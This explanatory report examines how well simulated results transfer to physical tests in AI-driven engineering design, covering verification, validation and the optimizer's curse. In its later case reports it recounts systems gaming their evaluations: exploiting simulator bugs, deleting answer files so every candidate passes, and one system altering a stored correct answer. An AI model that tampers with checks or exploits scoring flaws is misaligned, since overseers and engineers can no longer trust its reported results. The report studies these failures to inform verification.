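# Simulation and physical testing in AI-driven engineering: how far simulated results hold, and who verifies them

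## Background: simulators, physical tests and AI design agents

Engineering simulation is the use of a computer program to calculate how a part or machine would behave before anyone builds it. An engineer describes the object and the loads on it, and the program (the simulator) solves physics equations to calculate, for example, how far a beam bends, how hot a chip runs or whether a robot falls over. The practice goes back at least to the 1960s, according to Machine Design's *Standardizing Computational Models* (2023). For most of that time, people drew the designs and used simulation to check them, but AI systems now produce some of the designs too. A design agent is an AI system, usually a large language model with software tools, that proposes a design, simulates it and revises it based on the result, often for many rounds without a person stepping in.

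The value of a design from such a loop depends on whether the simulator's feedback can be trusted while the agent works and whether simulated results transfer to the physical object. It also depends on who checks the tests, if the agent that made the design also set them up, ran them and reported them.

### What a simulator computes

Take a steel bracket: a flat bar 30 mm wide and 10 mm thick that sticks out 100 mm from a wall and carries 500 N, roughly the weight of 50 kg, at its tip. The load bends the bar most sharply at the wall, so the stress (the force per unit of area inside the metal) peaks there. For a plain bar a textbook formula gives the peak:

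σ = 6FL / (bh²) = 6 × 500 × 100 / (30 × 10²) = 100 N/mm², or 100 megapascals (MPa).

Ordinary structural steel starts to deform permanently at about 250 MPa, its yield strength. Dividing the yield strength by the peak stress gives a safety factor of 2.5. A similar formula, 4FL³ / (Ebh³), gives a tip drop of 0.33 mm, where E is the stiffness of steel, 200,000 MPa.

The simple formulas no longer fit if the bar has a hole or an added rib. Finite element analysis handles such shapes by dividing the part into a mesh of thousands of small blocks, setting up equations for the forces between neighbouring blocks, and solving them all together. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (Starostina, Hermann and colleagues, 2026) used about 37,000 blocks for one magnesium stent, a small tubular scaffold that holds a narrowed blood vessel open.

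Computational fluid dynamics does something similar for air and liquids. The program divides the space around or inside an object into cells and balances the mass, momentum and energy that pass between them to calculate drag, pressure or cooling. Using cells small enough to capture every swirl in a turbulent flow would take too much computation for most engineering runs, so engineers approximate the small swirls with a simplified model.

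Rigid-body simulation models a moving machine as solid parts that cannot bend, linked by joints and motors, and calculates the contacts and forces at each time step. *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026) simulated small robots this way in the program MuJoCo, giving every part a collision shape, a mass and a joint model. The real robots' frames sagged and their joints pulled apart. A basic rigid-body model does not include these effects unless someone adds them.

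A surrogate model is a fast learned approximation of a slower simulator. Engineers run the simulator on a sample of designs, fit a statistical model or a neural network to the results, and can then estimate results for a new design almost instantly. The estimate includes the simulator's errors plus the surrogate's own, which are usually larger for designs far from those sampled. Surrogates also need data. The stent has about 1,650 adjustable values, and Starostina and colleagues could run only fifteen simulations, which would give a surrogate about one data point for every hundred of those values.

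Simulators of the same type can differ widely in fidelity, meaning how much of the relevant physics they represent and how accurately. For the stent's design work, Starostina and colleagues used a reduced model that takes about two hours per run. It simulates the stent expanding and springing back, but leaves out the earlier step of crimping the stent onto a balloon, as well as accumulated damage, the vessel and manufacturing tolerances. A fuller model with crimping and damage takes 17 to 39 hours. One design by the agent had 25% less strain than the original in the reduced model and 14% less in the fuller one. The two models also used different magnesium alloys, so the drop from 25% to 14% does not measure the effect of fidelity alone.

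### The design agent's loop

*Physics-in-the-Loop* (Berger, Usama and colleagues, 2026) describes a design loop that starts from a requirement in the form of a "load case", a file that lists where the part is held, which forces act on it and the space it must fit into. One language-model agent turns the load case into a modelling plan, and another writes the geometry as Python code for a computer-aided design (CAD) library. A reviewer agent checks whether the shape connects the supports to the loads and stays inside the permitted space.

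The next step is the simulation set-up, which covers everything the solver needs besides the shape: the mesh, the material, the loads, the boundary conditions (where and how the part is held) and the solver settings. *A Multidisciplinary Design and Optimization (MDO) Agent Driven by Large Language Models* (2025) lists cleaning up geometry, meshing and placing boundary conditions among the tedious manual steps that require an experienced engineer. In Berger and colleagues' system, most of the set-up is ready-made. The load case fixes the supports and forces, the material is always the same aluminium, and a standard program makes the mesh.

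After the solver runs, a last agent reads the result. The target is a safety factor between 2 and 5 with as little material as possible. A part below 2 is too weak, and one above 5 uses more metal than it needs. If the part misses the range, the agent reports where stress concentrates or where material carries little load, and the planner and the CAD writer try again, up to ten times. Each pass takes about half a minute on average. The agents can inspect the solver's numbers but cannot alter them.

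The stent loop has the same structure but is much slower. The agent proposes up to three designs per round, writes down a prediction for each, and waits hours for the results. It then reads tables of strain for every bend in the stent and can analyse the full output with its own code. People wrote the simulation set-up and a fixed scoring script. But Starostina and colleagues cite several systems in which language models write and run finite element and fluid analyses themselves from a plain-language description, so the models also decide what is tested.

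None of this changes the language model's weights, the numbers set by training. Berger and colleagues did no training and cleared the model's context after every run, so the agent lost whatever it had learned from the solver. Nehme and colleagues had their agents write a file of lessons after each task and gave it back to them at the next difficulty level, so what the agents learned carried over only as text.

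A developer can also use reinforcement learning to train the model on simulator scores. The model produces many designs, the simulator scores each one, and the developer adjusts the weights so that high-scoring designs become more likely. Berger and colleagues mention this only as a possible extension. Training this way can let a flaw in the simulator shape the weights, and the resulting habit can turn up later in designs for which nobody ran that simulator. If an agent only uses the feedback while working, the flaw misleads it on the design at hand, and the record of the session may show where.

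### Verification and validation

Engineers split the question of whether a simulation is right into verification and validation. *What is Verification and Validation?*, a leaflet from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and NAFEMS, an association of simulation users, defines verification as establishing that the computation accurately represents the underlying mathematical model and its solution. Validation establishes how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use. *Reproducible Validation and Replication Studies in Nanoscale Physics* (2020) repeats the usual slogan that verification means solving the equations right and validation means solving the right equations.

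Verification has two parts, code verification and calculation verification. Code verification looks for bugs in the program, typically by comparing its output with problems that have exact solutions. Calculation verification estimates the error that comes from dividing a continuous object into a mesh of blocks. The analyst does this with a mesh study, repeating the run with smaller blocks to see whether the answer settles. Software vendors do most of the code verification, but they cannot guarantee a mesh that somebody else made, and NAFEMS and ASME say that the lack of a mesh study is often the largest omission in solid mechanics. If a design agent is in charge of the mesh, the agent or its supervisor is responsible for calculation verification.

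The bracket shows how a simulation can pass verification and fail validation. Suppose an analyst models its end as held perfectly rigid at the wall. The program gives a tip drop of 0.33 mm, which matches the formula and does not change with smaller blocks, so the simulation passes verification. But when someone screws the bracket to a real wall and hangs the load on it, the tip drops 1.2 mm. The fixing has tilted by half a degree, which over 100 mm adds 0.87 mm at the tip. The program solved its equations correctly, but they were for a fixing that could not tilt. NAFEMS and ASME use the same boundary as their example. A "clamped" end is easy to specify in mathematics but does not exist in any laboratory.

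Whether the rigid-wall model is *invalid* depends on its use. It may serve well for predicting whether the steel will yield, because the tilt hardly changes the stress in the bar, but it fails to predict whether the shelf will stay level. A simulator is therefore validated only for a particular purpose and range. The NPARC Alliance's *Validation Assessment*, a guide to fluid simulation hosted by NASA, states that nobody can validate an entire code, only its use over a range for which experimental data exist; outside that range, its results are predictions. A design agent that invents unusual shapes will tend to leave that range, and the simulator may not stop or give a warning when this happens.

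Calibration means adjusting uncertain inputs, such as friction, until the simulation matches measurements. It is easy to confuse with validation. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that validation needs data that were not used for calibration, since a model with enough adjustable parameters can match almost any results once they are known. NAFEMS and ASME recommend withholding the experimental results from the modellers until they have committed to their predictions, because people who can see the results tend to tune the model to match them.

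By these definitions, the check of the stent in the fuller model compares two simulations, although Starostina and colleagues put it under the heading of validation. The check is useful evidence that the gain does not depend on the reduced model's simplifications, but both models could share an error that only measurements on a real stent of the new design would expose.

### The simulator's verdict and the physical outcome

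A little notation keeps the later evidence comparable. Let V be the simulator's verdict on a design, with V = 1 for a pass and V = 0 for a fail. Let Y be the physical outcome, with Y = 1 if the built design works and Y = 0 if it does not. The false-pass rate is

Pr[Y = 0 | V = 1],

the probability that a design fails physically, given that it passed in simulation. If the bracket may sag by at most 1 mm, it has V = 1 (0.33 mm predicted) and Y = 0 (1.2 mm measured): a false pass.

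Nehme and colleagues define the same quantity and call it the sim-to-real gap. This report keeps the term's broader meaning, the difference between performance in simulation and performance in the physical world. A gap in this sense doesn't always produce a false pass. The bracket's gap is 0.87 mm whatever the requirement, but if the limit were 2 mm, the bracket would no longer be a false pass.

Nehme and colleagues built 135 robots by hand and found that 66% of simulated passes were confirmed in physical tests, a false-pass rate of 34%. A false-pass rate depends on how the experimenters define a pass. In these trials, a simulated robot had to succeed from three slightly different starts, while a real one needed only one success in up to three tries. If the real robots had been required to succeed on every try, the false-pass rate would have been the same or higher.

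The false-pass rate also depends on how many of the proposed designs are good. Suppose a simulator wrongly passes 5% of bad designs and correctly passes 95% of good ones. If half of all proposed designs are good, the false-pass rate is 0.05 × 0.5 / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5), or 5%. If only one in fifty is good, the rate is 0.05 × 0.98 / (0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.02), or 72%, even though the simulator is equally accurate. A false-pass rate measured on easy tasks, where most proposals are sound, is therefore a poor guide to the rate on hard ones. The rate also doesn't count good designs that the simulator rejects. Experimenters seldom learn about those because they rarely build a design that failed in simulation.

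### Simulation and physical testing compared

Simulation is usually cheaper and faster than physical testing, sometimes by a very large margin. Nehme and colleagues' agents ran 16,427 simulations, while the physical robots took an estimated 240 hours to assemble, repair and test, a little under two hours each. However, a single run of the fuller stent model takes longer than building and testing several of those robots.

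Simulations and physical tests differ less in repeatability than one might expect. The same program with the same input will normally return the same answer, or very nearly, but a new mesh of practically the same object may give a different one. When Starostina and colleagues rebuilt four stent designs with struts a thousandth of a millimetre thinner, the strain scores changed by up to 0.003, and they decided to ignore any difference below 0.004, about 2.5% of the original design's score. Physical test results vary more visibly because no two specimens, fixings or operators are quite alike.

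Simulation looks most attractive for rare conditions. An analyst can simulate a child swinging from the bracket, a missing screw or steel softened by fire a thousand times without hurting anyone, while a laboratory can test a few such cases at best. But measurements are also scarcest for rare conditions, so simulations of them are often the least validated, even though they are the hardest to replace with physical tests.

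Simulations and physical tests also leave out different things. A simulation includes only the physics that somebody put into it. A physical test includes friction, flex and loose joints whether or not anyone thought of them, which is the main reason for doing one. But it includes them only for the specimen tested, under the conditions of that test. A bracket that holds in a dry laboratory may still fail after ten damp winters, and a robot that crosses one test course may fail on another.

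Measurements also have errors. *Verification & Validation*, a course from the simulation software maker Ansys, includes an example in which the measured deflection of a beam is 0.0071 inches, plus or minus 0.0005. That is an uncertainty of 7%, so two simulations that differ by less than that may both agree with the experiment.

Small samples are a bigger problem. If all three brackets tested hold, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. If ten are tested and all hold, the upper bound falls to 26%. Getting it below 1% takes about 300 tests without a failure, which is affordable for brackets but not for most machines.

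## Theory: why searching for the best simulated design magnifies the simulator's errors

The bracket's false pass came from one wrong assumption about one part. A design agent, however, may compare thousands of candidates and keep the one with the best simulated score. A design can score best because it is good or because the simulator's error happens to improve its score, and usually it wins for both reasons.

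### Sources of error

Simulated and measured results differ for at least four reasons. Numerical error is the solver's inaccuracy, which a mesh study estimates. Uncertain parameters are inputs, such as friction, that engineers know only roughly. Missing physics is what the equations leave out, such as the tilting fixing in the bracket example. Finally, the built part never matches the nominal design exactly. If the 10 mm bar comes out at 9.8 mm, its tip drops 6% further, because bending stiffness is proportional to the cube of the thickness.

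A surrogate adds its own error. *Combining Field Data and Computer Simulations for Calibration and Prediction* therefore treats the limited number of simulation runs as a separate source of uncertainty. The score can also be wrong even when the physics is right. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated pedestrian to find ways of colliding with a factory robot. They trace reward hacking, in which a learner earns a high score through unintended behaviour, to simplifications or bugs in the simulator, or to a reward that differs from what its designer meant, which a better simulator would not fix.

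Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, gave statisticians the standard way to write this down:

measurement = simulator output + model discrepancy + measurement noise

or, in symbols, y(x) = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε. Here x is the design and its test conditions, θ is the set of uncertain parameters, and η is the simulator. The discrepancy δ(x) is the systematic error that remains even with the best possible θ. It depends on x, so the simulator can be accurate for one design and badly wrong for another.

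Measurements show only the sum of these terms, which makes δ hard to separate from θ. Suppose the simulator predicts that the bracket's tip will drop 0.33 mm, but an engineer measures 1.2 mm. The engineer could match the measurement exactly by lowering the steel's stiffness in the simulator from 200,000 to about 55,000 MPa, with no discrepancy, or by keeping the stiffness and adding a discrepancy of 0.87 mm. But if the agent proposes a bracket twice as long, the softened steel gives a drop of 9.6 mm and the constant discrepancy gives 3.5 mm. If the fixing tilts in proportion to the turning force on it, the real bracket drops about 6.2 mm. An engineer would reject steel that soft, but many parameters, such as the friction in a joint, have no familiar value to check against.

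More varied measurements help, and *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) recommends using several outputs or operating conditions. Here, a gauge at the wall would reveal the tilt. But *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) cites work by Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan showing that Kennedy and O'Hagan's method gives biased parameters when the simulator is systematically wrong, unless the analyst already knows the form of the discrepancy.

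Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, find that the method can give unreasonable parameters and still predict the physical response fairly well, since errors in θ and δ can cancel. There is no reason to expect this to continue far from the tested designs. Kennedy and O'Hagan model δ as a smooth random function, so a measurement on one design is informative about similar ones. For a design unlike any that has been built, the estimate of δ comes almost entirely from the analyst's assumptions.

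### The optimizer's curse

Suppose design i has an unknown true merit μᵢ and a simulated score Vᵢ = μᵢ + eᵢ, where the error eᵢ averages zero. The simulator is then right on average for any design chosen before seeing the scores. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that if the design is instead chosen for having the highest score, its true merit still tends to be lower than that score.

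To see by how much, let the true merits of 1,000 designs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the errors follow an independent bell curve with standard deviation σ. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1 + σ²). The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard bell curve averages 3.24, so the best simulated score averages

3.24 × √(1 + σ²).

Only a fraction 1/(1 + σ²) of the variance in the scores comes from true merit. A design with score V therefore has an expected true merit of V/(1 + σ²). With σ = 0.5, the best score averages 3.62 and the winner's true merit averages 3.62/1.25 = 2.90. With σ = 1.0, the figures are 4.58 and 2.29. The same calculation for other numbers of designs gives:

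| Designs searched | Best score, σ = 0.5 | Its true merit | Best score, σ = 1.0 | Its true merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 4.31 | 3.44 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

With a perfect simulator, the agent would have found a design with merit 3.24 among the 1,000, so the error leads it to a worse design as well as an inflated forecast. In this table, searching more widely still finds better designs, although the winner's score rises faster than its true merit.

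The bias does not depend on the bell curves, which simplify the arithmetic. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the bias from Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of the highest score is at least as large as the highest average score. If each score is right on average, the highest score must on average equal or exceed the merit of the best design, and therefore the merit of the chosen design, which cannot be better than the best.

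The expected overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates, N, if large errors are no more common than under a bell curve. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, prove that it is then at most 2σ√(ln N), and that in some cases it grows at about this rate. Going from a thousand candidates to a million raises the bound by only 41%.

The curse is also weaker when one candidate is clearly better than the rest. With three options of equal true value and errors of standard deviation 1, the expected disappointment is 0.85. It falls to 0.54 if the true values are one unit apart, and to 0.07 if they are three units apart. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their article, which had printed 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in their simulation.

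### Shared errors and searches that find the flaws

So far each design's error has been independent. If the designs share part of their error, for example because the simulator makes everything a little too stiff, that part shifts every score equally and does not affect which design wins. If σ = 1.0 and the errors of any two designs have a correlation of 0.75, the part that varies between designs has a standard deviation of 0.5, and selection inflates the winner's score by 0.72 rather than 2.29. But every prediction still contains the shared error, which has a standard deviation of 0.87.

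Similar designs can also share the same error. A simulator that leaves out buckling, the sudden sideways collapse of thin parts under compression, will overestimate the strength of many thin-walled designs. An agent looking for light parts will tend to choose thin walls, so its ten best candidates may all share this error, and replacing the best with the second best would not avoid it.

Agents also usually start each revision from designs that scored well, so whatever raised the score, including any error, carries over into the next round. In *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (2026), a study of power-electronics modules, the optimisers exploited surrogate error at the edges of the design space, where the surrogate had the least data to learn from.

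*WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger example, in which optimisers designed aircraft wings using a surrogate that takes about a second per wing, backed by fluid simulations that average about 30 processor-core hours. The surrogate returns a number for every wing, even when the fluid simulation cannot build a mesh or converge. When one optimiser searched using only the surrogate and sent its 32 best wings for full simulation, 37% returned a valid score at the highest of three lift targets, 26% at the middle one and none at the lowest. These failures occurred in the simulation software and don't prove that the wings could not fly.

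If errors are rare but large, the table's conclusion changes, and a larger search can produce a worse design. In several recorded cases, designs have exploited simulator flaws. Suppose one design in a thousand triggers a bug that adds 10 to its score, and σ is 0.5 otherwise. Any such design wins, whatever its true merit. A search of 100 designs usually contains none, and the winner's true merit averages about 2.0. A search of 1,000 contains at least one about 63% of the time, and the average falls to about 1.2.

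A surrogate's overall accuracy does little to prevent this. In a case like one Ma and Zhao construct, half of 1,000 designs have merit 1 and half have merit 0. The surrogate scores 999 of them exactly right but gives one worthless design a score of 1.1. Its R², the share of variation in merit that it explains, is above 0.99, yet the agent picks the worthless design every time because it has the highest score.

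### Base rates and the number of physical tests

When the simulator only passes or fails designs, the share of passes that are false depends on the share of candidates that work. The simulator in the earlier calculation passes 95% of working designs and 5% of the others. If 10% of 1,000 candidates work, it passes 95 working designs and 45 that don't work, so 32% of its passes are false.

A second simulator with the same error rates would cut this to about 2.4% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. If both simulators leave out the same physics and make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 32%. The value of a second simulation therefore depends on how much its errors differ from the first one's, which its accuracy figures do not measure.

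Physical tests avoid shared modelling errors, and the earlier bounds for small samples follow from a short formula. If a design fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Sixty tests without a failure therefore support a claim that the failure rate is at most 5%. A 1% target requires about 300 tests, which matches Ma and Zhao's figure. The 3/n shortcut slightly overstates the upper limit for small samples, giving 30% instead of 26% for ten tests without a failure. Yang and colleagues use a two-sided interval, which puts the limit for the same result at 31%. A single failure among many tests raises the limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

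The rule requires independent tests of the thing the claim is about. Testing 300 copies of one bracket measures the failure rate of that bracket. To measure the agent's false-pass rate, the tests have to cover 300 different brackets designed by that agent. Even for a single bracket design, if all the copies come from one bar of steel, the results may be a poor guide to copies made from another bar.

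Selection can also reintroduce bias at this stage. A bracket that fails 20% of the time has an 11% chance of passing ten tests in a row. If an agent tests ten such brackets and reports only the best run, the chance that at least one passes all ten tests is about two in three. The 3/n bound holds for a design chosen before the tests began, so the test count has to restart at zero after each revision.

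### Possible remedies and their assumptions

The simplest correction is to lower the winning score. In the bell-curve example, dividing it by 1 + σ² removes the bias, but only if the engineer knows how large the errors are. Someone who assumes σ = 0.5 when it is really 1.0 would reduce a score of 4.58 to 3.67, when the design is worth only 2.29. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, 2026) reports a version of this correction that outperformed other methods in simulations and in evaluations at Meta Platforms, even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong.

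If every design has the same expected error, this correction changes the forecast but not which design is chosen. Penalising uncertainty can change the choice, because it subtracts more from designs whose scores are less certain. In one WingBench run, the surrogate predicted lift-to-drag ratios of 32.8 and 35.7 for the agent's first two wings, and the fluid simulation returned 32.1 and 33.2. The agent then subtracted a penalty that grew with a wing's distance from the surrogate's source data, and its next wing reached 33.4. Two observations are little evidence for such a penalty, and the wing after that did no better.

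Penalizing uncertainty helps only if the estimated uncertainty is large where the error is large. Distance from the training data may be a usable estimate of a surrogate's errors, but it doesn't measure errors caused by physics missing from the simulator that produced the data. Training a surrogate to be deliberately pessimistic can also fail. Ma and Zhao trained two this way, using the same method. One gave safe lower limits, but designs chosen with the other fell below its lower limit 30% of the time.

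In robust optimisation, the agent simulates each design over a range of values for uncertain parameters such as friction, stiffness or thickness, then prefers the design with the best average or worst-case result. Researchers who train robot controllers use a related method called domain randomisation. Both methods assume that some setting within those ranges reproduces reality closely enough. Varying the stiffness of the bracket's steel by 5% in the rigid-wall model raises the predicted drop from 0.33 mm to at most 0.35 mm, far below 1.2 mm. Varying the stiffness of the fixing would have revealed the problem, but only if someone had thought to include it.

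Multi-fidelity search uses a fast, less accurate model to choose candidates for a slower, more accurate one. *WingBench* suggests that the slower model's results help most when they change which designs the optimiser generates next. At the middle lift target, optimisers that could only pick from a fixed list of the designs the surrogate ranked highest ended with a valid wing in four of ten runs. An optimiser that used the fluid simulations to redirect its search ended with one in all ten. The average quality of the valid wings was almost the same in both cases.

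Multi-fidelity methods assume that the low-fidelity model's errors are limited, or at least that it ranks designs usefully, which may be true for one design target and not another. In *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design* (2026), relying on the low-fidelity model alone gave much worse results for designs meant to block a band of frequencies, but similar results for designs meant to let one through. The paper suggests that designs that let a band through were more common in the design space. Even when multi-fidelity search succeeds, it corrects the low-fidelity model only towards the high-fidelity one. If the high-fidelity model is also a simulator, the search can still settle on a design that scores well because of that simulator's errors.

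Ma and Zhao argue for using a limited number of physical tests on the designs that the search selects. Suppose an agent picks the best of 100 candidates in each search, and an engineer wants at most 1% of its picks to be badly overrated. To guarantee this by testing random candidates, the engineer would have to show that at most one candidate in 10,000 is badly overrated. Under the 3/n rule, that takes about 30,000 tests that find no badly overrated design. If the engineer instead tests the winners of repeated searches, about 300 such tests are enough. The smaller number is enough only if later searches work like the tested ones, so a retrained surrogate or a new kind of candidate requires new tests.

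Results from the winning designs can also improve the model. In the power-module study, the researchers added new simulation runs in the region the optimiser had been moving towards, and two rounds removed most of the surrogate's error at the key trade-off designs. Applying the same idea to physical tests assumes that the discrepancy varies smoothly, so that testing one design gives information about similar ones. Ma and Zhao add that predictions may guide what to try, but only true evaluations may support the final claim. Their proof assumes nothing about the surrogate's quality, but it does require true evaluations. They had these in their experiments because they were tuning machine-learning models and could train every candidate. For a machine part, only a physical test of the relevant property comes close to a true evaluation.

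### The size of the errors

Whether this effect matters in practice depends on the typical size of the simulator's errors (σ), how correlated they are and how often large ones occur. Theory doesn't supply these values. With 1,000 designs and σ = 0.1, the best-scoring design has an average score of 3.26 and an average true merit of 3.23, a difference few engineers would notice. With σ = 2, its average score is 7.25 and its average true merit is 1.45.

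A published error percentage does not show whether the best simulated design is also the best real one. The power-module study's simulator came within 15% to 34% of the measured warpage without any fitting, compared with 2.9% to 5.7% for an earlier commercial model. The best simulated module may still be the right choice if the error is the same for every module, but if the error varies between designs by more than their real differences, the choice is little better than chance. To find out which is the case, someone has to build and measure several of the designs.

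## Case reports: designs that exploited simulator flaws, and analyses that misled engineers

The rare bug in the last section, which added 10 to a score, was hypothetical, but researchers have run into many real bugs. Many of the recorded cases come from evolutionary algorithms, which score a set of designs, copy the best with random changes, and score the copies. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes about surprising results from such experiments, told by the researchers who ran them. A sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), adds 26 from reinforcement learning, language models and other areas, 16 of them newly documented.

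### Three faults that look alike

Suppose an agent returns a bracket that gets an excellent score but is useless on a wall. If the engineer asked only for the smallest sag, the agent may have returned a 40 kg block of steel. The block really would sag very little, so the fault is in the objective. If the simulator treats the bracket's attachment to the wall as perfectly rigid, the predicted sag is wrong, and the fault is in the simulator. If the simulation is right but the scoring script reads the movement at the wall instead of at the tip, the fault is in the measurement.

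Each fault needs a different fix. A more accurate simulator would correct the rigid-wall prediction, but it would still predict, correctly, that the 40 kg block hardly sags, and the script would still read the wrong point. Building the bracket and measuring its sag would also reveal the rigid-wall error, but the heavy block would pass that test.

Dharna and colleagues divide their cases between flawed rewards and flawed environments but call the boundary fuzzy, as a case from Lehman and colleagues illustrates. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point, for which the model gave a very low energy. The physicists patched the model, but the next search produced a result that broke another physical law, and the physicists ended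 the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues list this under badly specified objectives, but by the distinction used here the fault was in the simulator, because the physicists did want low energy and their model calculated it wrongly.

### Flaws in simulated physics

In 1997 Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design control software for the gear that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the pressure on the drums to stop the aircraft quickly without straining the aircraft, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but the algorithm produced near-perfect solutions almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the algorithm and began to suspect the physics simulator, where a force too large for the computer to store rolled over to zero. The winning software braked so violently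 that the simulator sometimes recorded no force. The episode led to research on using evolutionary search to find software bugs.

A short calculation would have shown that this result was wrong, without any knowledge of the code. A 20-tonne aircraft landing at 60 metres per second carries 36 megajoules of kinetic energy. Stopping it within 100 metres takes an average force of 360 kilonewtons, regardless of the software controlling the drums.

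Cheney and colleagues evolved the bodies of simulated soft robots to move across the ground. Their simulator advanced time in small steps and, to save computation, used longer steps for robots with fewer cells. The search produced robots with only a few cells. During one long step, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected contact and pushed them back up. This gave the robots energy with no physical source, and they vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

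The length of the time step matters a great deal. A cell falling at 1 metre per second can sink 1 mm into the ground in a step of a thousandth of a second, and 10 mm in a step of a hundredth. If the program treats the ground as a stiff spring, the deeper cell gets a push ten times as strong and a hundred times as much energy. Cheney and colleagues increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum body size and changed how the program chose its time step. Repeating the winning run with a shorter step, much as engineers repeat an analysis with a finer mesh, would probably have revealed the problem. Karl Sims had a similar problem in the 1990s, when his simulated swimmers gained speed by twitching small body parts faster than his program could accurately calculate.

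Baker and colleagues (2020) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes, ramps and walls. They used MuJoCo, as Nehme and colleagues did to simulate their robots. In early versions the play area had no edge, and the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it. The hiders then learned to push a ramp into a corner of the enclosure at an angle that sent it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. The seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter.

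Surfing worked because the agents could apply a force to themselves even when they were off the ground. That flaw was in how the researchers had set up the agents' movement, so a different contact solver would not have removed it. A widely used simulator therefore does not protect against errors in a particular set-up, including those a design agent makes when it writes the set-up itself.

Flaws in a surrogate can be harder to repair because there may be no faulty line of code. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a neural network to imitate the video game Doom, then trained a controller entirely inside the imitation. In some runs the controller moved in a way that stopped the monsters from ever shooting and made fireballs disappear as they formed, neither of which happens in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such strategies lead to situations unlike the network's training data,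 where its predictions are wrong. The controller could also read the network's internal state, which gave it more to exploit than a player of the real game would have.

### Correct physics with the wrong objective or measurement

Gagné and colleagues evolved a system of lenses that outperformed two supposedly near-optimal families of designs by a factor of two. The system met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick, which nobody had thought to forbid.

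A controller trained on a flawed objective can also pass a physical test. Degrave and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train a controller for a tokamak, a fusion reactor that confines hot plasma with magnetic coils. On the real machine in Switzerland, the controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, but it used coils intended for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the reactor. The plasma physicists asked the team not to use that strategy again, so the team removed those coils from the controller's options and retrained it. The original controller had met the requirement of stable plasma, and would have failed the test only if the requirements had also limited mechanical strain.

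Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained a robot claw to grasp objects by asking people to compare short video clips of its attempts. The camera showed the scene from only one side, and the controller learned to hold the claw between the camera and the object so that it appeared to have a grip. The fault was in the measurement, since the goal was reasonable and the exploit did not require an error in the physics. The researchers added visual cues to help the judges estimate depth.

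An agent that can run code may be able to change how its work is measured. GenProg, an evolutionary program that repairs software, scored its candidates by comparing their output with files of correct answers. One candidate deleted the files, and the test then gave every candidate a perfect score. According to Alex Novikov, one of the developers of FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs, FunSearch found where the computer stored the correct answer and changed that answer. Berger and colleagues' design agents could read the solver's numbers but not change them, so they could not tamper with the results in this way.

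### Designs fitted to one piece of hardware

Testing every candidate on real hardware removes the simulator's errors, but a search can then fit the hardware too closely. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one, working directly on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal connections can be rearranged. Lehman and colleagues recount that a perfect solution appeared after 5,000 generations, but it worked only at the laboratory's temperature and relied on manufacturing quirks of that one chip. When Thompson disabled parts that were not connected to the main circuit, expecting no effect, performance got worse because the circuit had been using subtle electromagnetic coupling with those parts.

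This is another example of the optimizer's curse, except that the design exploited the quirks of one chip instead of a simulator's errors. To design a circuit for production, an engineer would need to score each candidate on several chips at several temperatures, then test the best one on chips not used in the search.

The surroundings can also become part of a design. Bird and Layzell (2002) tried to evolve a circuit that produces a steady 25 kHz signal without capacitors, which normally help set the frequency. One circuit earned a near-perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was acting as a radio receiver, using the tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplifying signals from nearby computers. It might have produced nothing useful in a room without computers. The scoring program measured only two milliseconds of output, about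 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the signal seemed stable over that short time. The test was physical, but its result was wrong because the measurement was too brief.

### How researchers collected the cases

Each of these cases is good evidence that a particular failure can happen, and in most of them the cause is known. They cannot show how often such failures happen, because nobody counted the searches in which nothing went wrong. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose what they call a "greatest hits" collection, so surprising or funny exploits were more likely to be included than dull ones.

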